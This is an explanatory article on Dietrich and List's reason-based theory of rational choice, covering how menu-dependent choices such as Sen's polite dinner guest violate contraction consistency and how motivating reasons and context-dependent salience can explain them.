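# Dietrich and List's reason-based theory of rational choice and menu-dependent preferences

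## Why the standard theory of choice struggles with menus

The reason-based theory of rational choice is a formal account of how a person's reasons lead to preferences and, through them, to choices. Franz Dietrich, of the Paris School of Economics, and Christian List, who worked on it at the London School of Economics, developed the theory. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013) proposed that an agent's preferences follow from the reasons that move the agent at the time, together with a stable ranking of combinations of reasons. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) extended the idea to choices that change with the options on offer.

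Dietrich and List intended their theory as a generalisation of the one that economists and decision theorists ordinarily use. The ordinary theory assumes that an agent has a single ranking of the options and chooses the highest-ranked one available. It is simple and influential, but it struggles to explain why some people who seem perfectly sensible choose differently between two options once a third is added.

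### Options, menus and rankings

An *option* is something an agent can choose, described independently of what else is on offer, such as an apple, a job in banking, or a slice of cake of a certain size. A *menu* is the set of options available in a given choice. A *choice function*, C, specifies which option the agent chooses from each menu, or which options if the agent treats several as tied. It covers menus the agent may never face, so it describes a disposition to choose rather than just a record of past choices.

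A *preference relation* compares options two at a time. Write x ≽ y for "the agent likes x at least as much as y". The relation explains a choice function (economists say that it "rationalizes" the function) if, for every menu K,

C(K) = {x in K : x ≽ y for every y in K}.

In the standard theory, an agent always chooses whatever is at least as good as everything else on the menu. Dietrich and List illustrate this with fruit. Someone takes the apple from {apple, banana, coconut}, from {apple, banana} and from {apple, coconut}, and takes the banana from {banana, coconut}. The ranking apple, banana, coconut explains all four choices. If the same person instead took the banana from {apple, banana}, no "at least as good as" relation would fit. The choice from the full basket requires the apple to be at least as good as the banana, so the apple should be among the fruits chosen from the pair. Dietrich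 and List count this in the theory's favour, because it shows that the hypothesis of a ranking behind someone's choices is falsifiable.

The altered example violates *contraction consistency*, the condition that an agent who chooses an option from a large menu also chooses it from any smaller menu drawn from the large one that still contains the option. Every choice function that comes from a single ranking satisfies this condition. To see why, suppose the agent chooses x from a large menu L, so that x ≽ y for every y in L. Now take a smaller menu S that lies inside L and contains x. Everything in S is also in L, so x ≽ y for every y in S, and x is among the options the agent chooses from S.

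The proof does not require the preference relation to be transitive (x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z) or to compare every pair of options. So if an agent's choices violate contraction consistency, no fixed preference relation over the options can explain them, even an intransitive or incomplete one.

Choices can satisfy contraction consistency even when no preference relation fits them. Someone could treat every pair of the three fruits as tied but take only the apple when all three are available. These choices satisfy contraction consistency, but no relation fits them, because the banana is as good as each of the others and so should be chosen too. In 1971, Marcel Richter found the necessary and sufficient condition for a relation to fit. An option x on a menu must be among those chosen if, for every option y on that menu, the agent has chosen x from some menu that also contained y.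 The menu puzzles violate even contraction consistency, so that weaker condition is enough to show that no relation fits them.

Contraction consistency is also called "Sen's α", "Chernoff's axiom" and sometimes "Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives", according to *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020). The paper warns that the last name also refers to a different condition in Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice.

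### The polite guest

The best-known trouble comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, attacked the practice of imposing conditions like this one on choices without asking what the choices are for. In the example that Dietrich and List take from Sen, a dinner guest never accepts the largest slice of cake, out of politeness, and takes the second largest instead. So:

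C({small, medium}) = {small}

C({small, medium, large}) = {medium}

The guest takes the medium slice when offered all three. When the large slice is removed, the guest takes the small one, even though the medium one is still available. This violates contraction consistency. No ranking of the slices can fit both choices, because the first requires medium ≽ small and the second requires that medium ≽ small be false. Otherwise, the medium slice would be among those the guest chooses from the remaining two.

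*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura 2008) quotes at length a version from Sen's own text that uses apples. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and out of decency takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. Sen saw "nothing particularly 'inconsistent'" in this pair of choices, and it is hard to disagree, because the guest follows a rule, can state it, and applies it the same way every time.

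Weakening the condition to forbid only outright reversals does not save the ranking. Under the weaker condition, an option the agent strictly rejects in favour of another on a small menu may tie with it on a larger one but may not beat it. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that examples of this kind violate this condition too. The guest does so by strictly preferring small to medium on one menu and medium to small on the other.

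Another idea is to allow two rankings, one for short menus and one for long ones. The model of menu-dependent ownership in *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) is close to this: one agent chooses from small menus, and a second takes over once the menu has grown enough and keeps control as it grows further. Such choices can break contraction consistency at most once as a menu shrinks step by step. But if an extra-large slice is added to the guest's table, the guest takes the large slice from four, the medium from three and the small from two, which breaks contraction consistency twice in a row. Longer menus would add more breaches, so two rankings divided by menu size can't explain the guest's choices.

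### When the menu carries news

Sen's other well-known case has the same formal structure. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person accepts, preferring tea to staying at home. When the acquaintance then offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person stays at home. This again violates contraction consistency, because the person chooses to stay at home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, where that option was also available.

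Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace this structure back before Sen, to a restaurant story that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told in 1957. A customer chooses fish over steak. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer switches to steak because, in their experience, only good restaurants serve snails, and a mediocre one would ruin a steak.

In both stories the menu is evidence. Sen called this the "epistemic value" of a menu, and Bossert and Suzumura show how to account for it with a fixed ranking of outcomes. They separate what the person picks (tea, cocaine, home) from the outcomes the person cares about, and let the menu change the person's beliefs about which outcome a pick will lead to. Suppose the person ranks tea in a drug-free house first, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people use cocaine, and taking cocaine last. When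 only tea is on offer, accepting it could lead to either kind of tea. Once the host mentions cocaine, accepting tea is certain to lead to the worse kind. If the person prefers the gamble in the first case to staying at home, they will choose as Sen describes.

Another reason to give the tea case less weight is that it depends on the order of the menus, as Baccelli (2013) observed in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*. If the host offers cocaine first and then withdraws it, the guest has already learned what kind of host this is, and will presumably stay at home both times. A choice function can't represent this, because it assigns choices to menus regardless of their order. Gekker (2002), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, reports a related reply by the economist Kaushik Basu. Suppose the host never offers the cocaine but takes a packet of it out of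 a bag while repeating the invitation to tea. The menu is the same as before but the choice may well differ, in which case the guest has no well-defined choice function. In these stories the guest responds to information about the host, and the menu is only one possible source of it.

The cake example differs from the others under a test from Bhattacharyya and colleagues, which is whether one can state what the agent cares about without mentioning the menu. "I want a well-cooked steak" and "I don't want to mix with drug users" both pass, because the menu matters only as a clue to whether an option meets the standard. "I don't want to take the largest slice" fails, because whether the medium slice is the largest depends on the other slices. The guest has already seen the size of every slice and so learns nothing when the large one appears, but taking the medium slice is modest when the large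 one is there and greedy when it isn't. Neither better information nor showing the menus in another order would remove the pattern, so the polite guest is the harder case for the standard theory.

### Can choices be inconsistent on their own?

Sen concluded from cases like these that the idea of purely internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without bringing in something from outside it, such as objectives, values or norms. As Gekker explains the reasoning, the statements "A" and "not A" contradict each other whatever anyone's purposes are, but acts such as choosing x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} do not contradict each other in that way.

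Suppose a second guest also chooses the small piece of cake from two and the medium piece from three, but wants as much cake as possible. Only this second guest is making mistakes. Yet the two guests have identical choice functions, so we can't distinguish them by their choice functions alone.

Baccelli separates two claims that Sen conflates: that every formal condition on choice has reasonable exceptions, and that such a condition binds a rational agent only given assumptions about what the agent prefers. Baccelli doubts the first claim and thinks that examining Sen's examples closely strengthens the second. This distinction seems right. The tea case no longer looks like an exception once we hold the person's beliefs fixed, but to see that, we have to know what the person believes and wants.

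Bossert and Suzumura tried to accept Sen's criticism while keeping a fixed ranking. They add a norm, which lists the options that may not be taken from each menu, and the agent picks the best option the norm permits. In the cake example, the norm rules out medium from {small, medium} and large from {small, medium, large}. A guest who prefers bigger slices will then take small from the first menu and medium from the second, as required.

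The repair works, but Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on what the list may contain. If it prohibits every option except the ones the agent chose from each menu, any choice function passes the test. They do not recommend arbitrary norms, but the explanation has content only if one has independent grounds for thinking that the agent accepts this norm and not another. Those grounds lie outside the choices, where Sen said one would have to look.

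How we classify the polite guest also matters for *coherence arguments* about what rationality requires. These arguments aim to show that an agent whose preferences break certain axioms can be led into an avoidable loss, and conclude that capable agents will satisfy the axioms. They usually rely on a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less money. Whether the polite guest can be money-pumped depends on whether we take the guest to be trading slices alone or slices together with the other slices on offer.

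### What Dietrich and List think is missing

Dietrich and List think the standard theory struggles with the polite guest because it lacks an account of how agents *perceive* their options. The theory treats options as items with no internal structure, and the agent simply has preferences over them. But a slice of cake has a size, a flavour, a position on the plate and a relation to the other slices, and the guest attends to only some of these. A modeller who describes the option only as "medium slice" leaves out the feature that motivates the guest.

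Dietrich and List think the same gap explains why a preference relation can be a poor explanation of choice even where one exists. If someone asks why you went into teaching rather than banking, "because I preferred it" is true but tells them very little. A better answer mentions what you saw in each career. The gap also limits prediction, since a ranking of options the agent has already met doesn't help predict how they will rank a new one unless we know which features of the old ones mattered to them.

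The objection most relevant to menus is that the standard theory fails to distinguish between very different kinds of choosers. In the framing experiments of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants reversed their choices when the experimenters reworded the options without changing the information. Under the theory's consistency conditions, those participants and the polite guest make the same mistake. Dietrich and List want to distinguish the participants' bounded rationality from the guest's sophisticated rationality. They also give the example of a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, and against it if they have not. The menu, reform or no reform, is the same in both cases. They therefore speak of the *context* of a choice, meaning the menu plus any other features of the situation, such as its background or the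 way someone has framed it.

Dietrich and List reached this position in stages. Their 2013 paper, published in the philosophy journal *Noûs* and going back to a draft of October 2009, is mainly about preference. They take the agent's motivating reasons as given and derive the agent's preferences from them. They discuss choice functions only in a late section, where they note that they have so far assumed the reasons to be independent of the menu, and sketch what might happen if the reasons varied with the menu.

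The 2016 paper, in *Economics and Philosophy*, builds on that sketch to explain choice itself. In its account, the context can determine which properties matter to the agent, and these can include properties that an option has only in relation to its context, such as being the largest slice on the plate. The series also addresses ethics. According to List's *Reasons, rationality, and choice* (2018), a joint 2017 paper in *The Philosophical Review* uses a choice-theoretic framework to represent moral theories.

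## How motivating reasons determine preferences

In their 2013 paper, Dietrich and List model reasons as propositions, such as "the dish is poisonous", that are true of some options and false of others. A *motivating reason* is a proposition that may affect the agent's actual preferences about the options it is true of. If someone goes to a café because they crave coffee, one of their motivating reasons is that coffee is available there.

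Let M be the set of reasons that motivate the agent at a given time. Different sets can lead to different preferences, so Dietrich and List give the agent a family of preference orders, one for each psychologically possible M. Each order is transitive and compares every pair of options. The agent holds only one order at a time, and the others describe what the agent would prefer if motivated by different reasons. For example, a policy maker who thinks only about cheap oil may prefer invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy, but reverse that preference after starting to care whether a policy leads to war.

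Dietrich and List leave it to psychology and philosophy to explain how a proposition gets into M. The agent may only need to have the concept, or may also need to understand what it involves, since someone can know that a policy leads to war without really understanding what war is like. Or the agent may have to be paying attention to the proposition. The formal results hold whichever account is right.

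### Two axioms and a weighing relation

Dietrich and List impose two conditions on how preferences may vary with M. Under the *same-reasons axiom*, the agent is indifferent between two options if exactly the same motivating reasons are true of both. A car buyer who cares only about whether a car is cheap and fast is indifferent between two cheap, fast cars of different colours.

Under the *added-reasons axiom*, if M grows and none of the new reasons is true of either x or y, the agent's preference between x and y stays the same. So someone who starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux shouldn't change their preference between two dinners without wine.

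Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample to the axiom. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant for teetotallers. He then starts to care about Bordeaux, which makes his attitude to food more sophisticated, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so the axiom seems to fail. Dietrich and List reply that the example leaves out one of the new reasons. Along with "Bordeaux is served", the proposition "the food is sophisticated" has become motivating, and it is true of the vegan restaurant.

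The reply is plausible here, but someone could defend the axiom in a similar way whenever it seemed to fail, by positing another unmentioned reason. We can therefore test the axiom only if we can find out what is in M by some means other than looking at the preferences.

Together, the two axioms have a strong consequence. According to Theorem 1, an agent's preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if a single *weighing relation* generates the whole family. The weighing relation, written ≥, ranks combinations of reasons. For every M and every pair of options,

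x ≽ y under M if and only if {R in M : R is true of x} ≥ {R in M : R is true of y}.

One direction is easy to prove. If a weighing relation generates the preferences, the agent must be indifferent between two options with the same motivating reasons, and adding motivating reasons that are true of neither option doesn't change the preference between them.

For the other direction, we build the weighing relation from the preferences. An option *shows* a combination of reasons under M if those reasons are exactly the members of M that are true of it. We rank combination S at least as high as T if, under some M, the agent likes an option that shows S at least as much as one that shows T. This ranking could be inconsistent with the agent's preferences if a different pair of options shows S and T under another set, M′, and the agent ranks that pair the other way round.

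We can rule this out by considering only the reasons that M and M′ have in common. These include all the reasons in S and T, so cutting M down to the common reasons removes only reasons that are true of neither option in the first pair. By the added-reasons axiom, the agent's preference between those two options stays the same. The same holds for the second pair when we cut down M′. Both pairs are now compared under the same set of reasons. By the same-reasons axiom, the agent is indifferent between the two options that show S, and between the two that show T. Since preferences are transitive, the agent must rank both pairs the same way.

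This proof assumes that if M and M′ are both possible sets of motivating reasons, so is their overlap. It does not assume that every combination of reasons is possible, so some reasons may crowd out others. A companion paper, *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2012), cites Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donation in the United Kingdom with paid donation in the United States. Someone who focuses too much on the money may overlook that giving blood helps others.

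The weighing relation replaces the ranking of options as the stable feature of the agent. Dietrich and List allow it to represent either the agent's judgements about which combinations of reasons are better or merely a disposition to prefer some combinations to others.

### Health care, and reasons with weights

Suppose an agent compares four health-care systems using two possible reasons: A, "health care is available to everyone", and C, "health care is cheap for me". In the simplest kind of weighing relation, each reason has a numerical weight, and the agent adds the weights of the motivating reasons that are true of each option. Dietrich and List give A a weight of 2 and C a weight of 1. The table shows the total for each system. The symbol ≻ means strict preference, and ~ means indifference.

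| M | Both | Everyone only | Cheap only | Neither | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | both ≻ everyone only ≻ cheap only ≻ neither |
| {A} | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | both ~ everyone only ≻ cheap only ~ neither |
| {C} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | both ~ cheap only ≻ everyone only ~ neither |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tied |

An agent who cares only about cost prefers the system that is cheap but not universal to the one that is universal but not cheap. Once the agent also cares about universal access, the preference reverses. The weighing relation stays the same in both cases: {A, C} > {A} > {C} > ∅, where A is universal access, C is low cost, and ∅ is the empty combination.

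Additive weights fit the familiar idea that reasons count for or against something. But the two axioms also allow reasons to interact, so the same reason can favour an option in one setting and count against it in another. Philosophers call this view *holism* about reasons. For example, a diner might prefer fish to steak when only the food matters, but switch to steak once they also care about the Bordeaux that comes with both. The added-reasons axiom permits this switch because the new reason is true of both dinners.

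In the companion paper, Dietrich and List consider a stronger axiom that would forbid this kind of interaction between reasons. Under that axiom, new reasons leave a preference unchanged whenever they don't distinguish between the two options, including when they are true of both. Additive weights always satisfy this condition, since a shared reason adds the same amount to each option. Dietrich and List generally defend only the weaker axiom, because they don't want to rule out interaction in advance.

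### Three cars and a circular ranking

Every preference order in the family is transitive, but the underlying weighing relation need not be. Dietrich and List show this with an example in which only three cars are available. The Monster Hummer is fast and big, the Sports Beetle is fast and green, and the Family Hybrid is big and green. The possible reasons are that a car is fast (F), big (B) or green (G), and any set of these can motivate the agent. Suppose the agent treats all combinations of two reasons as tied, ranks each of them above the single reasons it contains, and ranks any single reason above none. The agent ranks the single reasons in a cycle, with {F} above {B}, {B} above {G} and {G} above {F}.

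| M | Hummer shows | Beetle shows | Hybrid shows | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {F, B, G} | F, B | F, G | B, G | all tied |
| {F, B} | F, B | F | B | Hummer ≻ Beetle ≻ Hybrid |
| {B, G} | B | G | B, G | Hybrid ≻ Hummer ≻ Beetle |
| {F, G} | F | F, G | G | Beetle ≻ Hybrid ≻ Hummer |
| {F} | F | F | none | Hummer ~ Beetle ≻ Hybrid |
| {B} | B | none | B | Hummer ~ Hybrid ≻ Beetle |
| {G} | none | G | G | Beetle ~ Hybrid ≻ Hummer |
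| none | none | none | none | all tied |

Each row is transitive, even though the ranking of the single reasons is cyclic. This is possible because no row compares all three single reasons. When all three reasons motivate the agent, every car shows two of them, so the agent compares pairs of reasons. When only two reasons motivate the agent, one car shows both and the others show one each, so the agent compares only two single reasons.

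The example can be extended with four more cars: a Ferrari that is only fast, an old diesel van that is only big, an Eco-Prius that is only green, and an East German Trabant that is none of these. Under {F, B}, the Ferrari ties with the Beetle and the van ties with the Hybrid, by the same-reasons axiom. The agent prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid there, and so must prefer the Ferrari to the van. Neither the Ferrari nor the van is green, so by the added-reasons axiom this preference stays the same when greenness also matters. By similar steps, the agent must prefer the van to the Eco-Prius and the Eco-Prius to the Ferrari under {F, B, G}. These preferences would be circular, but the theory assumes that every preference order is transitive. So an agent with preferences over all seven cars can't satisfy both axioms and keep the circle.

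Theorem 2 generalises this result. The possible reasons are *weakly independent* if, for every combination of reasons that can be true together, some option has exactly those reasons. The seven-car market satisfies this condition, but the three-car market doesn't. Under weak independence, an agent satisfies the two axioms if and only if a complete and transitive weighing relation generates all the agent's preferences. Theorem 2 also requires that any two possible sets of motivating reasons fit inside some larger possible set, so it doesn't cover someone who always stops being motivated by charity when money motivates them.

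Whether weak independence holds depends on which options we include. Anyone can imagine a car that is only fast, even if no dealer sells one, so the circle may disappear once someone asks the agent about such a car.

### From circular weighing to circular choices

So far M has stayed fixed while the agent compares the cars. Near the end of the paper, Dietrich and List let M depend on the menu. Suppose that a choice between two cars makes the agent care only about the reasons that distinguish them:

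- The Hummer and the Beetle are both fast, so size and greenness matter. The agent ranks {B} above {G} and takes the Hummer.
- The Beetle and the Hybrid are both green, so speed and size matter. The agent ranks {F} above {B} and takes the Beetle.
- The Hybrid and the Hummer are both big, so greenness and speed matter. The agent ranks {G} above {F} and takes the Hybrid.

The agent therefore takes the Hummer over the Beetle, the Beetle over the Hybrid, and the Hybrid over the Hummer. Money-pump arguments are used against cyclic choices like these. Whichever car the agent takes when all three are available, the agent rejects it in one of the pairs, so the choices also violate contraction consistency. No fixed preference relation over the cars can explain them.

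Here the agent's choices form a cycle because the weighing relation does. With additive weights, this way of activating reasons could never produce a cycle, because leaving out the reasons that two cars share doesn't change which total is larger. Other ways of activating reasons could produce one even with additive weights. Suppose all three reasons have equal weight, but the agent considers only size when comparing the Hummer with the Beetle, only speed for the Beetle and the Hybrid, and only greenness for the Hybrid and the Hummer. The same cycle follows, even though the weighing relation has no cycle.

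In the companion paper, Dietrich and List respond to the worry that the theory is flexible enough to explain any choices. They argue that it becomes testable once we add a hypothesis about which sets of reasons are possible, which contexts activate which reasons, or how the agent weighs them. For instance, if at most three reasons can motivate the agent at once, options can differ in at most eight combinations of those reasons, so any preference order has at most eight levels. An agent who strictly ranked nine options would refute the hypothesis. If M is the same in every context, the theory reduces to a version of the standard one, which is also falsifiable. These answers are correct, but the testable predictions come mostly from the added hypotheses. The cyclical car choices count as evidence for the theory only if we can show independently which reasons each pair brings to mind.

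### Choosing under uncertainty

People usually choose between *prospects*, which assign a probability to each option, now understood as a possible outcome. Dietrich and List assume that for each set M of motivating reasons, the agent ranks prospects by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. They keep the same-reasons axiom for outcomes that are certain. They also extend the added-reasons axiom, so that new reasons don't affect a preference between two prospects if both give those reasons zero probability.

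Theorem 2* then states that, if the possible reasons are weakly independent, the agent satisfies these axioms if and only if a single function W assigns a number to each combination of reasons and thereby determines the agent's utilities under every M:

utility of x under M = W({R in M : R is true of x}).

Suppose the values of W are the health-care weights. One plan would certainly make care available to everyone but would not make it cheap for the agent. A second plan has an equal chance of achieving both aims or neither. When both reasons motivate the agent, the first plan is worth 2 and the second is worth 1.5, so the agent prefers the first. If only cheapness motivates the agent, the first plan is worth 0 and the second is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers the second.

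The sizes of the numbers now matter as well as their order. If W assigned 5 to having both features, the combinations would be ranked as before, but when both reasons motivate the agent, the second plan would be worth 2.5 and the agent would prefer it to the first.

The agent maximises expected utility while the set of motivating reasons, M, stays the same, but may switch to a different utility function when M changes. Dietrich and List assume that the agent maximises expected utility for a fixed M, rather than deriving it from the axioms about reasons. The standard theory is the special case in which M never changes and contains enough reasons to allow any assignment of utilities to the options.

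Dietrich and List doubt that we could, in general, keep a single utility function by treating each change in M as new information. The agent's probabilities would have to change according to Bayes's rule, so the agent could never start to care about an outcome they had previously been unaware of. The agent would also have to be consistent over time. But a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts how tempting the wine will be. He may already know all about the wine, but fear that he will weigh his options differently once he is inside.

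### Explaining a preference and justifying it

Any preferences that satisfy the two axioms can be explained by reasons, however bad those reasons are. Dietrich and List therefore separate motivating reasons from *normative reasons*, which bear on the preferences an agent ought to have. If someone's driving is dangerous, they have a normative reason to stop, even if the danger doesn't bother them. The same mathematics applies to both kinds, but normative reasons, together with an acceptable weighing relation, determine the agent's ideal preferences.

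Cheap oil may explain why the policy maker supports an invasion, but it doesn't justify the preference. The preference is justified only if the policy maker's reasons, and the way they weigh them, are right or at least permissible. If universal access to health care really is more important than one's own costs, for example, a voter who considers both but puts personal cost first has the right reasons but weighs them wrongly.

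A preference can also be merely *justifiable*, meaning that good reasons would have supported it but the agent did not form it for those reasons. Dietrich and List note that when people are criticised, they often pretend that the good reasons were their own.

People can disagree because different reasons motivate them or because they weigh the same reasons differently. Two voters may disagree about health care because only one has thought about universal access, and discussion might bring them together by changing what motivates the other. If both care about access and cost but weigh them differently, agreement will be harder to reach. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change how someone weighs reasons. If it often does, the weighing relation is less stable than the theory assumes, and changes in M, the set of motivating reasons, explain only some changes of preference.

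### Does the theory capture an agent's reasons?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, broadly accepts the formal model but doubts that the properties in M are always the agent's reasons. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup is in M would predict the same preference, though the colour is not one of your reasons. Swapping the cups would expose the mistake only if M stayed the same.

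Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define M as the set of properties that are reasons for the agent's preferences over the options. This definition excludes the colour of the cup, but it relies on the idea of a reason, so M can no longer be used to explain what a reason is. The definition also leaves unclear how changes in attention could explain changes in M, because attending to a property is different from having it as a reason.

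Even under this definition, M leaves out some ordinary reasons. Suppose your reason for carrying an umbrella is that it is raining. We can describe your options in enough detail to include everything you care about. In one, it is raining, your arm is in a slightly awkward position, and you are warm and dry. In the other, it is raining, your hands are free, and you are cold and wet. You prefer the first because you are warm and dry. It is raining in both, and you don't value the rain.

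The best reply is that the theory concerns reasons for preferring one fully described outcome to another. The rain is a different kind of reason because it affects whether an action will bring about something you value. If getting wet has a value of −5 for you and carrying an umbrella has a value of −1, a 10 per cent chance of rain gives going without an expected value of only −0.5, so you leave the umbrella at home. Once you learn that it is raining, going without has a value of −5, so you take the umbrella, even though what you value has not changed.

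Itai Sher (2018) models this other kind of reason in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*. In *Sher on the weight of reasons*, Schwarz explains that Sher measures the weight of a reason by how much the desirability of an act would change if one learned that reason.

The reply saves the theory but narrows what it explains, and some of Dietrich and List's own examples don't fit the narrower theory well. The person who goes to the café presumably cares about drinking coffee, and the coffee's availability matters only because it lets them do so. Likewise, a poisonous dish is bad because of what happens to people who eat it. To explain choices like these, we need the agent's beliefs about each action's consequences, as well as M and the weighing relation. The polite dinner guest fits better, because the guest plausibly cares, for its own sake, about not taking the largest slice, even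 though which slice is largest depends on the others on offer.

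## How the 2016 model explains menu effects, and what it rules out

The 2013 theory takes the set of motivating reasons as given, but in the 2016 model the context determines it.

Dietrich and List now define a property as something that is true or false of an option *in a context*. An *option property* depends on the option alone. For example, a yoghurt is low-fat whatever else the shop sells. A *context property* depends on the context alone, such as whether the shop stocks premium brands or plays background music. A *relational property* depends on both, since the same yoghurt can be the cheapest in one shop but not in another.

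A *reasons structure* has two parts. The first is a salience rule, M, which gives for each context K the set M(K) of properties that matter to the agent there. The second is a ranking, ≥, of bundles of properties, which stays the same in every context. The agent perceives each option as a bundle of the properties that matter:

bundle(x, K) = {P in M(K) : P is true of x in K}

The agent then chooses the options with the highest-ranked bundles:

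C(K) = {x in K : bundle(x, K) ≥ bundle(y, K) for every y in K}

This is the standard rule with bundles in place of options. The ranking need not be transitive or complete, as long as it gives the agent something to choose in every context.

Dietrich and List place one constraint on M. If two contexts have the same context properties, the same properties must matter to the agent in both. This prevents a modeller from explaining away any awkward choice by supposing that the agent cared about something else at the time. The modeller has to name a feature of the context that accounts for the change. The circular car choices in the 2013 paper arose because each pair of cars brought different reasons to mind. To explain them in the 2016 model, the modeller would need context properties such as "every car on offer is fast".

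In the 2016 model, choices can depend on the context in two ways. Under *context-variance*, the agent cares about different properties in different contexts. Under *context-relatedness*, the agent cares about relational or context properties, such as whether a slice of cake is the largest on offer.

### Four people and a fruit basket

Dietrich and List illustrate the model with a basket of apples, bananas and chocolate-covered pears, each of which can be big, medium or small. They treat the three sizes as properties and add two others. "Chocolate-offering" is a context property, true when the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit. "Polite" is a relational property, true of a fruit that is not the last of its kind in the basket.

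Bonnie always takes the largest fruit. Pauline takes the largest fruit that isn't the last of its kind, or the largest overall if every fruit is the last of its kind. Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets, but if there is chocolate in the basket, the smell makes him hungry and he takes the largest. William chooses like Pauline unless he smells chocolate, in which case he chooses like Bonnie.

| Chooser | What matters without chocolate | What matters with chocolate | Context-variant? | Context-related? |
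|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | size | size | no | no |
| Pauline | size, politeness | size, politeness | no | yes |
| Coco | nothing | size | yes | no |
| William | size, politeness | size | yes | yes |

Suppose the basket contains two small apples and one big banana. Pauline perceives each apple as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}. Her ranking is:

{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}

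So she takes an apple. If someone removes one of the apples, the other becomes the last of its kind, and she takes the banana. This violates contraction consistency, because she no longer chooses the remaining apple from the smaller basket. Her ranking of bundles does not change. The guest who avoids the largest slice of cake has the same kind of reasons structure, with "not the largest slice" in place of "polite".

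William has the same ranking as Pauline, so he also takes an apple from the original basket. But if someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear, he stops caring about politeness. He perceives the apples and the pear as {small} and the banana as {big}, so he takes the banana, while Pauline would still take an apple.

Coco's choices satisfy contraction consistency, but they violate Richter's stronger condition. He is willing to take a small apple when the only alternative is a big banana, and also when the only alternative is a small chocolate-covered pear. But when all three are in the basket, he is willing to take only the banana. So no fixed ranking of the fruits fits his choices either.

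Dietrich and List regard Bonnie as rational in the classical sense and Pauline as rational in a more sophisticated way. Coco and William would count as boundedly rational from the classical perspective, since a smell changes what they care about. But Dietrich and List don't claim that context-variance is always a failing. A judge can rationally ignore family ties in court and care about them at home, even though this makes the judge's motivation context-variant.

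### One pattern of choice, two explanations

Both kinds of explanation can often account for the same behaviour. One example is the *attraction effect*, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982. When people are choosing between two options, A and B, adding a third that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B tends to make them choose A.

Suppose job A pays $50,000 for a 50-hour week, job B pays $40,000 for 35 hours, and job C pays $45,000 for 55 hours. Job A *dominates* C, meaning that it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Job B doesn't dominate C, because C pays more. Dietrich and List simplify the effect by assuming that the agent chooses whichever option dominates the most others on the menu. A and B tie when they are the only jobs available, but the agent chooses A once C is added.

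In the context-related explanation, the agent always cares about how many of the available jobs each job dominates, which is a relational property. The context-variant explanation uses only option properties, such as "dominates C", which is true of A whatever else is on the menu. This property matters to the agent only when C is available. Both explanations imply the same choices, but in the first the agent values dominance as such, while in the second the jobs on offer draw the agent's attention to particular comparisons.

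Dietrich and List prove in their Proposition 3 that for every reasons structure there is another that produces exactly the same choices and in which the same properties matter in every context.

We construct it by letting every context property, and every property that ever mattered to the agent, matter in all contexts. Each bundle then contains a description of its context. To rank two bundles from the same context, we leave out the properties that didn't originally matter in contexts of that kind and apply the old ranking to what remains. The constraint on M guarantees that we can determine from the context properties which properties to leave out.

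For Coco, size and "chocolate-offering" would now matter in every context. He would rank all bundles without "chocolate-offering" equally, and rank those with it by size. His choices would be the same as before, but the explanation is less natural because it treats the presence of chocolate as something Coco cares about, when it seems only to make him hungry.

Proposition 3 means that choices alone can never show that an agent's motivation is context-variant, although they can show that it is context-related, given a fixed list of properties. For example, if a basket contains two small apples and one small banana, Pauline takes an apple and never the banana. All three fruits have the same option property on the list, "small", so only a relational property can explain her choice.

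This is a problem for the plan to separate bounded from sophisticated rationality, because the distinction often depends on whether a change of context alters what the agent cares about. Dietrich and List suggest also using evidence such as what people say about their reasons and how their brains respond to particular properties. They also recommend simpler explanations, but we often have to choose between a small set of relevant properties that varies with context and a large set that stays constant, and either could count as simpler.

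Schwarz also points out that menu effects don't require the set of relevant properties to vary. Pauline is an example, since the same four properties matter to her in every context. Schwarz is not entirely convinced that a varying set helps explain framing effects either, though it may seem more useful there. "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" are true of the same yoghurts, so a model in which the wording matters must count them as different properties. Dietrich and List allow this, but Schwarz worries that an outcome might then no longer determine the list of properties that represents it.

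### Predicting choices from new menus

Explanations that fit past choices equally well can still predict different new choices. Unlike a ranking of familiar options, a reasons structure can apply to a new option, because that option may have familiar properties.

Dietrich and List define three methods of prediction, which differ in how closely a new context must resemble the observed ones. The most cautious method applies only if the new context offers exactly the same bundles of properties as an observed context, including properties that don't matter to the agent. The boldest method requires only that the new context offer the same bundles of properties that *do* matter as some observed context, and that it match an observed context in every context property that affected what mattered to the agent in the past.

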